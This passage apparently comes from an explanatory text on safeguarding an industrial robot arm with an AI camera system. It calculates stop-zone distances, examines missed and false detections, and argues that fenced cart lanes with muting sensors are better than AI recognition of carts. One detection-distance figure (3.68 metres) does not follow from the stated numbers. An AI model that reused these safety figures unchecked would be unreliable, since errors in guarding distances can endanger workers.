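The AI camera system lets the arm keep working when someone passes near the edge of the stop zone. When the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, the same calculation gives a stop zone of only 2.64 metres. If the camera system slows the arm in time, a worker can walk past at 2.8 metres without stopping it. If detecting the person, slowing the arm and changing the zone take 0.4 seconds in total, the person walks 0.64 metres in that time, so the camera system has to detect them at least 3.68 metres from the base.

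If the camera system misses the worker, the arm keeps moving at 1 metre per second and the larger zone stays active. The scanners stop the arm when the worker reaches 3.04 metres. At ten approaches an hour and one miss per 1,000 approaches, this causes one extra stop every 100 hours on average. If the system mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the arm runs at half speed until someone moves the coat. If a camera fails, the arm slows down and stops picking up castings, because it can no longer check what they are.

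Only the rule about approved castings depends on recognition with no presence sensor as a backup. A worker might leave a hammer in the crate, and the arm could then place it in the machine. Checking the weight would catch some of these mistakes. If the wrong object could make the machine throw out fragments, the machine also needs a guard strong enough to contain them.

Using the camera system to recognise carts and cancel the stops they cause would save the factory very little time. A cart moving at 0.5 metres per second takes about 5 seconds to travel from the edge of the stop zone to the dock. If each arrival or departure stops the arm for 8 seconds, including the restart, 15 carts an hour cause 4 minutes of stops. With only one dock, the arm has no castings to pick up for most of that time anyway.

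With two docks, the arm could unload one cart while another arrives, and the factory might recover most of the 4 minutes. But the camera system could mistake the worker for a cart and cancel the stop that protects them. The integrator could instead fence off a separate lane for each cart, with muting sensors at an entrance only slightly larger than the cart. The arm could then keep working while a cart arrives, without relying on AI to distinguish the cart from a person.
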